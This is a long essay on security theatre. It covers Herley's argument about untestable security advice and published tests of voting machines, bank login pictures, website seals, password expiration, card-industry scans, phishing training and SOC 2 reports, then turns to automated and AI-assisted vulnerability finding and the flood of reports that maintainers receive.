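Herley's main example was advice about passwords. Experts told people to make them long and complicated, use a different one for every account, never write them down and change them regularly. He could find no organisation that backed this advice with a testable claim or with evidence that it reduced harm. The US government's computer emergency team called its recommendations "tips", which avoids making any claim. Herley concluded that nobody was getting feedback on whether the advice worked, not that it was worthless. Researchers have since tested some of it, including the rule about regular changes.

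Rules that are reasonable individually can also be impossible to follow together. Someone who follows the advice by using a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts (a bit is one yes-or-no choice) has to remember 4,000 bits, plus another 525 to know which password belongs to which account. Herley compared this to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. People have to ignore some of the advice, but nobody can tell them which parts matter least. When other researchers surveyed 231 security experts, they found wide disagreement about which recommendations were important.

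### Where measurement can settle the matter

Herley's argument concerns only the claim that people need a measure. A test can still refute the claim that the measure does its job, as Hobbs and the undercover airport testers both showed. Such a test can expose a measure as theatre, but it can't show that people would be just as safe with nothing in its place.

Claims about rates of harm are also testable, as Herley acknowledged, if somebody says in advance when the measure should make a difference. For example, the claim that accounts with a measure will suffer half as many hijackings over the next year could turn out to be false. The rarer the harm, the larger the study needed to test such a claim. If thieves hijack 1 account in 100 each year, a study with about 4,700 accounts in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, at the usual 5% significance level. If they hijack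 1 in a million, each group would need about 47 million accounts.

Grigg illustrated the same point with two financial companies. Barings, a British bank, seemed perfectly secure until a single breach ruined it. Visa suffers millions of frauds a year, pays for them out of its income and remains fairly solid. If a measure against card fraud doesn't work, Visa will therefore soon see the losses in its accounts. Grigg also advised companies to keep attacks visible enough to learn from.

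In practice, organisations also drop measures because they are expensive or annoying, without waiting for proof that they are unnecessary. The US government did this with the airport shoe rule in 2025, and the dispute that followed shows that officials who remove a measure risk being blamed if something goes wrong afterwards. Nobody notices the burden of keeping a useless rule for another year.

Falsifiability can be a difficult standard to apply because people can disagree about what would count as a refutation. Herley and van Oorschot acknowledge in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) that Karl Popper, the philosopher from whom Herley took the standard, once wrote that Darwinism was not a testable theory and later changed his mind. Herley's practical advice avoids much of this difficulty. In an interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure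 Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he suggested that anyone in charge of a security policy should describe the evidence that would convince them it was wrong. If they can't, he thought, the policy has a real problem.

### Measures kept for legitimacy

A policy may also survive because its main use is something other than protection. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the American sociologists Meyer and Rowan explained why organisations keep rules and departments that do little for their work. They argued that modern societies share beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings it money and improves its chance of survival, whether or not the structures make it more efficient.

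Those structures can interfere with the work, so organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They keep the official rule, but their staff do what the job requires. Close inspection would reveal the gap, so managers rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith".

Anderson's survey of cash machines contains some good examples of security theatre, though he did not use the term. On paper, the banks had strict protection against dishonest insiders. They split the secret key for each machine into two parts and gave them to two officials, so that no one person would know the whole key. But many branch managers handed both parts to the maintenance engineer, because they disliked standing around while he worked. Security modules could warn that a programmer might be tampering with them, but few banks had written the software to receive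 the warning.

Outside inspectors can miss such gaps. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied how auditing in Britain and North America spread from the early 1980s, growing from a check on company accounts into a way of supervising hospitals, universities and much else. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he called these audits "rituals of verification". He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system for checking its work instead of the work itself. The organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors want, and everyone feels reassured. One banking network in Anderson's survey "scrambled" its data by adding a constant to it. Its more than forty member banks presumably all had auditors and consultants who read the specification, yet nobody objected for five years.

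Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* rejects Power's diagnosis, while acknowledging its "extraordinary degree of success". Herley's question also applies to Power and to Meyer and Rowan, since a determined critic could call any audit a ritual. One way to answer it would be to compare organisations that pass an audit with similar ones that fail or never take it. If those that pass suffer as many break-ins, the audit is probably not measuring security. If they suffer fewer, the audit is either improving security or identifying organisations that were already careful, and in both cases it is more than a ritual.

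### When real protection pays

A small model can combine these explanations. It is an illustration with invented figures, and none of the writers above proposed it.

A company can sell real protection or a sham that looks the same. Customers can't tell the difference, so both bring in the same revenue. Real protection costs an extra amount *c*. If the company sells the sham, there is a probability *p* that an outsider will expose it, and exposure costs the company *L* in lost customers, refunds and fines. The sham therefore has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and real protection pays only when

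*pL* > *c*.

If *c* is $1 million and *L* is $5 million, real protection pays when the chance of exposure is above 20%. The table shows how the choice changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Expected cost of the sham | Expected cost of real protection | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure | $0.5 million | $1 million | Sham |
| 40% chance of exposure | $2 million | $1 million | Real protection |
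| 40% chance, but $0.3 million spent on lawyers cuts it to 10% | $0.8 million | $1 million | Sham |
| 40% chance, but the company has only $2 million to lose | $0.8 million | $1 million | Sham |
| 40% chance, but testers also wrongly condemn 30% of real protection | $2 million | $2.5 million | Sham |

The spending on lawyers shows why legal threats against researchers matter even when most fail. A company only has to make exposure unlikely enough that silencing testers costs less than doing the work. In the next case, a small firm that would go bankrupt anyway has less reason to fear a large penalty.

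The last row concerns the quality of the test. If testers condemn a sham with probability *p* and real protection with probability *f*, then real protection pays only when

(*p* − *f*) × *L* > *c*.

A test that can't distinguish the two fails both equally often, so *p* − *f* is zero and the incentive disappears, however large the penalty. This holds whether the test passes everything or fails everything. A lenient laboratory that the maker chose comes close to passing everything. If the public blames every company that suffers a break-in, careful or not, it comes close to failing everything. A seal like the one Edelman studied does more harm than a useless test, because dishonest sites get it more often than honest ones.

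Liability changes *L*. British banks could pass the cost of a phantom withdrawal to the customer, so their *L* was small until the lawsuits began. American banks had to pay unless they could prove the customer was cheating, so they lost money on each fraud even if nobody ever found the flaw behind it. Laws that force companies to reveal break-ins change *p*. California passed one in 2002, and in February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a large breach. Many other companies made similar announcements within a month. Grigg thought companies had been having such breaches all along without disclosing them.

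The extra cost *c* includes programmers' wages and the business lost by shipping late or putting off developers. Anderson argued that in markets where one product tends to win nearly everything, the first company to arrive has a huge advantage, so it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He also argued that Windows 95 and 98 had weak protection because strict security annoys developers, and a new operating system needs their applications to attract users. If the lost business raises *c* to $6 million while *L* stays at $5 million, real protection doesn't pay even if exposure is certain.

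Herding can reduce *L*. A company whose measure turns out to be useless can say that it followed best practice, and customers have no better alternative if all its competitors used the same measure.

The model assumes that the company knows which of its products is the sham. If Grigg is right, many companies don't. The threat of exposure may persuade such a company to pay for real protection, but the company won't know what to buy until somebody has tested the alternatives.

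## What researchers found when they tested routine security measures, 2003–2026

After the dispute over Florida's punch-card ballots in the 2000 presidential election, American states used federal money to buy touch-screen voting machines, many of which kept no paper record. Inspectors had certified the machines, but nobody had published the analyses behind the certificates and the makers kept their source code secret, so voters had to take the software on trust.

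### Certified voting machines

Diebold was the second-largest maker of electronic voting machines, and 37 states used its systems. After source code for its AccuVote-TS machine appeared on the internet, Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues examined a version of 49,609 lines. They first released their results in July 2003 and published them in 2004 as *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*.

Each voter received a smartcard, a plastic card with a chip, and put it into the voting machine. After the vote, the machine cancelled the card by changing one number stored on it. But the machine had no cryptographic way to tell a real card from a fake, so a voter could program a card at home to ignore the cancellation and then vote repeatedly. Officials who kept careful counts might notice more votes than voters, but they could not identify the false votes because the machine stored a card's serial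 number only when its holder decided not to vote.

Other protections were just as weak. An administrator's card had a four-digit PIN, but the card sent it unencrypted inside a short message. Someone with a stolen card could read the message and try every four consecutive characters in it as the PIN. The file that defined the ballot had no protection. The machine recorded votes by candidate number, so anyone who swapped two names in that file would also swap those candidates' votes.

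Kohno and colleagues argued that an outsider could have discovered even the most serious of these attacks without the source code. If so, the danger existed before the leak, and keeping the code secret had mainly hidden the danger from election officials.

The study had gaps because the code dated from April 2002, the researchers did not have the software that added up the results, and they had to guess at some polling-station procedures. Maryland and Ohio then hired three companies, which did their own analyses and confirmed that many of the flaws were still present in recent versions, including those on machines Maryland had just bought. One company, RABA, held a mock election in which its red team voted more than once with altered cards and tricked voters into choosing the wrong candidate.

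Diebold kept to its position when researchers at Princeton published another attack in 2006. It replied that good procedures made the vote accurate, and cited "numerous, stringent accuracy tests and third party security analysis". The researchers answered on their blog, Freedom to Tinker, that every independent analysis they knew of had found serious problems. Diebold had a point about procedures, since locks, seals and careful counting can block some attacks. None of these studies showed that anybody had altered a real election. But accuracy tests don't rebut the researchers' findings, because they only show that a machine counts correctly when nobody is interfering with it.

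In 2007 California gave its voting machines the kind of test that should have preceded their original certification. Secretary of State Debra Bowen gave University of California teams two months with the hardware, source code and manuals of systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, as Government Technology reported. Red teams also attacked the systems. Bowen's office put the reports online and held a public hearing on 30 July. Four days later she withdrew certification from all three systems and immediately restored it with conditions, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*.

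Under the conditions, each polling place could keep only one Diebold or Sequoia touch-screen machine, for disabled voters, according to Friedman, an election activist. If a machine crashed, officials had to take it out of service and audit all its votes by hand, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Hart's machines, which Bowen considered less vulnerable in some ways, were exempt from the one-machine limit.

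In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier complained that makers had faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate. He asked for real evaluations instead of "feel-good fake tests". Bowen partly addressed his complaint when she withdrew the certificate of a fourth maker, ES&S, for a system used in Los Angeles County because the company had not complied with the review.

### Pictures that were meant to prove a bank's website was real

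Phishing is the use of fake messages or websites to trick people into handing over passwords and other secrets. In the mid-2000s, US regulators told banks to strengthen their login systems, and many banks responded by asking customers to choose a picture when they registered. At each login, the site displayed the picture after the customer entered her username and before she typed her password. If it was missing, she was supposed to stop. Bank of America told customers that if they recognised their picture they would "know for sure" that the site was genuine.

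That claim was too strong even in principle, because a fake site can pass the username on to the real bank, collect the picture and show it to the victim. A missing picture could still warn customers of a cruder fake, but only if they noticed and acted.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University and asked each to look up a few facts online, such as the date of the last statement. Some used their own accounts. Others played an invented customer, and half of those received a hint that security mattered. Software on the laptop altered what the browser displayed while keeping the real connection secure. It first removed the padlock icon and the "https" that indicate an encrypted connection. It then replaced the picture with a misspelled notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning"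 feature. Finally, it showed a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing.

| Warning sign | Own account: entered password | Playing a part: entered password |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" missing | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
| Picture missing as well | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm. With 23 failures among 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 74% to 99%, so the picture probably did not protect most people like these. It may also have done some harm, since at least one participant said he had ignored the browser's warning because he then saw the right picture.

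In *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking* (2014), Lee and Bauer objected that the participants were students (61 of the 67 were) in a classroom, where people may feel safer than at home. The study may also have missed cautious people, since three refused to sign the consent form over privacy. Even if all three had used their own accounts and withheld their passwords, 23 of 28 participants would have failed, or 82%. The original researchers had also turned away eleven customers who did not know about the pictures or had never used them, which should have made the remaining group look more careful than the bank's customers in general.

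In Lee and Bauer's own study, neither paying people more nor reminding them of security changed how well the pictures worked. Many of the largest banks were still using them. Bank of America and Vanguard, an investment company, dropped theirs in 2015, eight years after the first test.

### Seals of approval for websites

A website seal is meant to help shoppers judge a shop they have never heard of. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to certify their handling of personal data. Anderson and Moore used an early version of Edelman's study of such seals to illustrate the market for lemons. The published version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), reports lower figures than the 3% and 8% they quoted.

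Edelman checked about half a million of the most popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visits sites automatically. The software gives each site a fresh email address and counts the junk mail that arrives. It also uses a virtual computer to install any programs the site offers and look for spyware.

| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
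| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| Certified by BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. If certified sites had been no worse than the rest, about 23 of them would have been untrustworthy. The actual number was 50, far more than chance would explain. The result was weaker but still held when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, where the rating software had more chances to detect a problem.

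In January 1998, 28 sites held TRUSTe certificates, and none was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. By January 2006, 1,554 sites held them, including less popular ones, and 3.4% were untrustworthy. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves, and had revoked two certificates in ten years. Of 3,416 complaints since 2003, it had found none that required a member to change anything.

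BBBOnLine, which checked applicants in more detail, appears to have done better, but the evidence is thin because it rests on three bad sites. When Edelman analysed only sites with forms or downloads, the association between BBBOnLine's seal and trustworthiness turned negative, though it was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine later closed the scheme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

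TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study when Edelman first circulated it, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy and measured conduct that the seal did not cover. TRUSTe was right about what the seal covered. A certified site could legally send its customers excessive email, although few shoppers would have guessed this from the seal. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which gave him a reason to think well of its data.

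TRUSTe also responded about four sites Edelman had named. Two had left the programme, and a third had never been certified but appeared on the customer list by mistake. This suggests a few of the 50 may have been errors too. Carolyn Hodge, speaking for TRUSTe in a comment under the reply, was more generous and credited Edelman with the removal of some companies from the programme.

The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it promised on its website. TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing, paid $200,000, and stayed in business.

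A security seal on a website is meant to show that a company has scanned the site for vulnerabilities. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues studied ten companies that sold seals for between $84 and $2,388 a year. They built an online shop with twelve known vulnerabilities and got eight of the sellers to scan it. The best scanner found five of the eleven flaws it was supposed to look for. Two found none, and four flaws escaped all eight. Three ordinary scanning programs each found five or six of eleven, about as many as the best seal seller.

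The researchers also asked 1,000 real sites with seals for permission to attack them. Nine agreed. A tester spent at most eight hours on each and found serious vulnerabilities in seven. In three of four shops, he could order goods at a price he chose. Nine volunteers out of 1,000 are a poor sample, so the true proportion might be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. Before testing began, the researchers had typed "don't" into one shop's contact form, and the apostrophe caused a database error, a sign that an attacker could send commands to the database through the form.

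To see whether shops with seals were more careful in general, the team matched 2,238 of them with sites of similar popularity in the same line of business. They checked both groups for common precautions that a visitor's browser can detect. The groups differed significantly on three of these, two of which were more common on the sites without seals.

The scans were also easy to cheat. Two extra lines in the shop's settings sent every scanner to a harmless page, and the shop passed. Even an honest scan could help attackers, because most seal sellers hid the seal if a customer failed to fix a flaw in time. Anyone who watched for vanishing seals would get a list of promising targets. Over two months, seals disappeared or reappeared on 333 sites.

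The researchers noted that seal sellers had a commercial reason to be lenient, because a shop that pays for a seal will not tolerate losing it to false alarms. During the study, McAfee split its product, and a site could then earn the seal by passing only a malware scan, which made the seal easier to earn without making the shop any safer.

### Forced password changes

For decades, organisations made people change their passwords every few months. The rule made sense when cracking a password took months, because a monthly change could replace it before an attacker finished. A change would also lock out anyone who had secretly stolen the old password. But this works only if the attacker can't guess the new password from the old one.

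Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested password expiration on old accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a change every three months. The university gave them 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the order their owners had chosen them. After months of computing, the researchers recovered 31,075 of the passwords. For 7,752 accounts, they had at least one recovered password that they could use to attack a later one.

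The researchers used a program that applied the kinds of small changes people make to an old password when they are in a hurry, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or moving the digits from the end to the front. The program learned which changes to try first from four-fifths of the accounts, and the researchers measured its success on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until they had tested it on every fifth.

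Given an old password and a scrambled copy of a later one, the program found the later one in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. An attacker guessing on a login page has far fewer tries. Zhang and colleagues reported a 17% success rate for such an attacker "in under five online password guesses in expectation", but that number of guesses is an average over the accounts where the attack succeeded. With a strict limit of five guesses, the success rate was 13%, and with ten it was 18%.

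The 41% rate may be too high for the university as a whole, because the sample left out accounts whose passwords resisted all cracking. If the program would have failed on all the omitted accounts, the rate would be about 31%. The rule did have some effect, since the program failed in most accounts, but changing a password does not reliably lock a thief out. Zhang and colleagues could not measure the rule's other suspected drawback, that people who must keep changing passwords choose worse ones, because they had no comparable accounts without the rule.

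In 2017, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for US federal agencies, dropped the rule requiring regular password changes, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes digital ID guidelines, eliminates changing of passwords*. It said organisations "should not" require regular changes, which in NIST's usage is advice. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned the advice into a prohibition. Login services "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", though they must force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

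NIST now also forbids rules that demand a mixture of letters, digits and symbols. It calls for passwords of at least 15 characters when nothing else protects the account, and requires services to reject any that appear on a list of common or stolen passwords. Its reversal on regular password changes is still consistent with Herley's argument that evidence can add security measures but never prove one unnecessary. Nobody proved that regular changes were useless. NIST dropped them after researchers showed that they helped less than people thought, and the nuisance was obvious to everyone. Private companies don't have to follow NIST, and some websites still demand changes every month or two.

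### Scans required by the card industry

The card companies' security standard, PCI DSS, requires many merchants to pass a scan every three months by a company that the industry's council has approved. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested these scanners much as Van Goethem and colleagues had tested seals. They built an online shop called BuggyCart in which they could switch 35 vulnerabilities on and off.

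"Security Certification in Payment Card Industry" (2019) tested six scanners used to certify that online shops meet the industry's security standard. The researchers built a test shop with known vulnerabilities, fixed only what each scanner required, and checked which vulnerabilities remained after certification. None of the six scanners fully followed the PCI Security Standards Council's scanning guidelines, and they certified shops that still had major vulnerabilities. Checking what remains after certification is a better test of a certificate than counting a scanner's first findings, because it shows how little a merchant can fix and still pass.

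The team then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with its own light scanner, which looked for violations without attacking anything. It found that 86% of the sites had at least one violation that should have made them non-compliant, though some of these would be hard to exploit. The researchers sent their results to the council. The council kept quarterly scans in its 2022 revision of the standard.

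### Phishing training

Employers commonly train staff to resist phishing with a yearly course and with fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks on a fake email is taken to a page of advice, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake.

Early trials supported phishing training. In *School of Phish* (2009), Kumaraguru and colleagues sent fake phishing emails to 515 volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University. Those who had received training were still less likely to give away information 28 days later, and a second lesson reduced that likelihood further. The training did not make them more reluctant to click on links in genuine messages.

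The trial at UC San Diego Health was much larger and closer to normal working life. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees. They randomly assigned employees to one of several kinds of advice page or to no training. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. How recently someone had taken the yearly course made no detectable difference.

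One reason was that few people read the advice. Three-quarters of visits to the training page lasted a minute or less, and in a third the employee closed the page immediately. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for a later email, but completion was not random, so they may have been more careful employees to begin with.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the Outlook one in December could therefore report a large improvement even if its staff had learned nothing. To rule this out, the company would have to compare trained staff with untrained staff who received the same email.

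The two trials do not directly contradict each other, because volunteers in a study probably pay more attention than hospital staff between tasks. The 2009 result may show what training can do for people who read it, but employers buy it for all their staff, whether or not they read it. Ho and colleagues suggested spending more on technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only at the correct web address. These automate the check that banks had asked customers to make by looking for a picture. The training is hard to drop because US law requires health-care organisations to have a security training programme, though not this particular kind.

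### SOC 2 reports and the accusations against Delve

Many companies that store data for other businesses answer new customers' questions about security with a SOC 2 report. This is an attestation, in which an independent accountant gives a formal opinion on statements by a company's managers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria, which always cover security. A company can add criteria for other areas, such as privacy or availability.

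The managers describe their system and list the measures they use to meet the criteria. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the description is fair and whether the measures were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also judges whether the measures worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the tests and results.

Suppose a company seeking a SOC 2 report states that it closes the accounts of departing employees within a day. The accountant might pick 25 people who left and compare the dates. If all 25 accounts were closed on time, that is decent evidence that the company does this routinely, although a company that missed the deadline for 11% of leavers would still pass the check about one time in twenty. The check provides no evidence about a flaw in the company's website that nobody had listed. The managers also choose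 many of the measures to be checked, and the company pays the accountant. A customer may learn a good deal from a SOC 2 report about how orderly a company is, but the report does not certify that a capable attacker would fail.

In March 2026 accusers alleged that Delve, a compliance start-up, had supplied its customers with near-identical SOC 2 reports. They said that 493 of 494 leaked drafts were almost the same. Delve denied the accusations.

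Shared wording alone would not prove that nobody had done the checks, because reports follow common criteria and suppliers have good reasons to use templates. Identical text would be much more suspicious in the parts that ought to differ, such as the description of each company's system or the exceptions an accountant found. Drafts also do not show what the accountant did before signing the final version. The accountant's working papers could, but customers do not normally see them.

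The accusation is a different kind of evidence from the tests of seals and scanners. If it is true, customers relied on worthless documents from one supplier. To find out whether SOC 2 reports predict security in general, researchers would have to compare break-ins at similar companies with and without the reports.

### Which measures survived

| Measure | Who required or chose it | What happened after the test |
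|---|---|---|
| Diebold and Sequoia touch-screens | State and local election officials | California limited them to one per polling place |
| Bank pictures | Banks, under pressure from regulators to strengthen logins | Many banks kept them for years; Bank of America dropped its version in 2015 |
| TRUSTe's privacy seal | Websites, to reassure customers | Survived, with a settlement over missed checks |
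| Security seals | Online shops, to reassure customers | Still on sale; McAfee made its seal easier to earn |
| Regular password changes | Employers and websites | NIST advised against them in 2017 and prohibited them in 2025 |
| Card-industry scans | The card companies | Survived |
| Phishing training | Employers, in some industries under legal duties to train staff | Still a legal duty in US health care, in some form |
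| SOC 2 reports | Business customers | No comparable test; Delve denies the accusations |

The clearest reversals came from Bowen's office and NIST. Both set rules for others, could change them without asking the makers, and earned nothing from the measures. Similarly, after the airport tests of 2015, repairs began once the results reached someone with power over the screeners. But NIST didn't make its first change until seven years after Zhang's study, which may have been only one of several influences.

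The seals and card scans had a different kind of customer. Shops buy seals to reassure visitors and scans to keep accepting cards. A scanner that misses half the flaws can serve both purposes, so bad test results gave shops little reason to cancel. A handful of well-known cases can't establish a rule, and the banks don't fit this one neatly, because they were free to drop their pictures at any time and mostly waited. Still, even a merchant who fully believed the BuggyCart study would have had to go on paying for scans to keep accepting cards.

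## Automated bug finding and the shortage of repair, 2016–2026

The researchers who tested voting machines, website seals and password rules each put weeks or months of skilled work into one result. Over one weekend in October 2026 and the days that followed, the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, received about ten new vulnerability reports a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Testing now took much less work, but somebody still had to read every report and repair whatever was wrong.

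### Fuzzing

Microsoft's SDL already included fuzzing, in which testers feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watch for crashes. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, named the technique in 1988, after noise on his telephone line during a storm kept crashing the programs he was using. He and his students then fed random characters to about 90 standard Unix programs and crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of them.

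Random input rarely gets far into a program. If a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes, a fuzzer that guesses blindly gets past the check about once in 4.3 billion attempts, because each byte has 256 possible values. Modern fuzzers do better because they track which parts of the program run.

1. The fuzzer takes a sample file and changes a few bytes at random.
2. It runs the program on the altered file and records which pieces of code the program executes.
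3. If the file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new starting point.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file so that a programmer can reproduce the crash.

If the program checks the four bytes one after another, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer can find the bytes one at a time, trying at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 values.

In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which does this for free for important open-source projects. A project's maintainers write a short piece of code that connects the fuzzer to their program. Google's computers then run it continuously, send the maintainers any input that causes a crash, and run that input again to check the patch. The details become public after 90 days at the latest, whether or not the bug has been fixed. By May 2025 the service had helped maintainers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities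 in 1,000 projects.

However, a fuzzer mostly detects crashes. If a login page accepts any password, the program keeps running and the fuzzer reports nothing.

AI agents can also look for mistakes of that kind. An agent is a language model that can read code, run programs and choose its next step based on the results. In October 2024 a Google agent called Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into most smartphones. Its operators had given it recent changes to the code and asked it to look for flaws similar to ones the developers had already fixed. SQLite's developers repaired the error the same day, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time, and it did not find the error.

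One missed error doesn't prove much, but agents improved quickly. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models.

### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's first update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with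 an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its public dashboard shows how many findings have reached each stage (Anthropic, 2026). The table combines these counts with some figures from the May update.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws, before any human check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,587 of the 1,752 checked (only those Claude rated high or critical) | 6,009 of the 6,376 checked (any severity) |
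| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The dashboard calls its third stage "disclosed". Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, warned readers of the public mailing list oss-security that the word means a vulnerability has been reported to maintainers, not published.

Many findings are held up before they reach a maintainer. Six outside security firms try to reproduce each candidate, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November they had reviewed 17% of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also lacks the capacity to report everything its reviewers have confirmed. Another 3,225 reports, 63% of all those sent to maintainers,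 went out without this independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything at once.

### What the patch count can show

Only 6% of the flaws reported by 22 May had been patched by then, but a low early count partly reflects how recently the flaws were reported. Anthropic gave maintainers 90 days, the deadline that Project Zero had made familiar. If Anthropic had sent reports at a steady pace from 7 April, and maintainers had patched each flaw at a random time within 90 days of receiving the report, only a quarter of the reported flaws would have been patched by 22 May, 45 days later, even though all of them would be eventually. If it had sent all the reports in the last two weeks of that period, about 8% would have been patched. So the May figure is not enough to tell whether maintainers were prompt or overwhelmed.

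Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low count. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count misses those patches. Others were overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also stated that flaws rated high or critical took two weeks to patch on average. An average taken so early understates the repair time, because it leaves out the slowest repairs, which had not happened yet.

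By November, timing explained much less of the low patch rate. The share of flaws with a patch had doubled to 12%, but the reports from May were now more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws in those reports, about 60% of the 1,596 flaws would still have been unpatched. The true unpatched share may be lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates. Makers patched 85% of the flaws Project Zero reported within 90 days, though many of those makers are large companies with paid security staff.

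Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, was harsher. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, its public list of individual findings, and called this a "staggering failure". The ledger had gained just 15 fixes since September, while the dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629. Garrity had already pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the two records disagreed, and the gap has since grown.

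Two of his other criticisms are weaker. He divided the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, most of which no maintainer had seen. He also treated 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own.

Garrity's claim about severity is better supported. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for "true positives" does not show how useful the reports are, because it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

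In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic's answer to questions about its data was "trust us", the phrase Space Rogue had used about Microsoft in 1998. The ledger partly addresses this. For each finding it shows a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not changed the text since posting it. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was real, and the details of most entries are still secret.

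### The flood of reports

The first machine-written reports were a nuisance because they were false. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, examined one in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The faulty function it described did not exist, and the crash had never happened. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but decided that this was a mistake. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

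Google went further on 1 October and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027 and in the meantime directed researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements.

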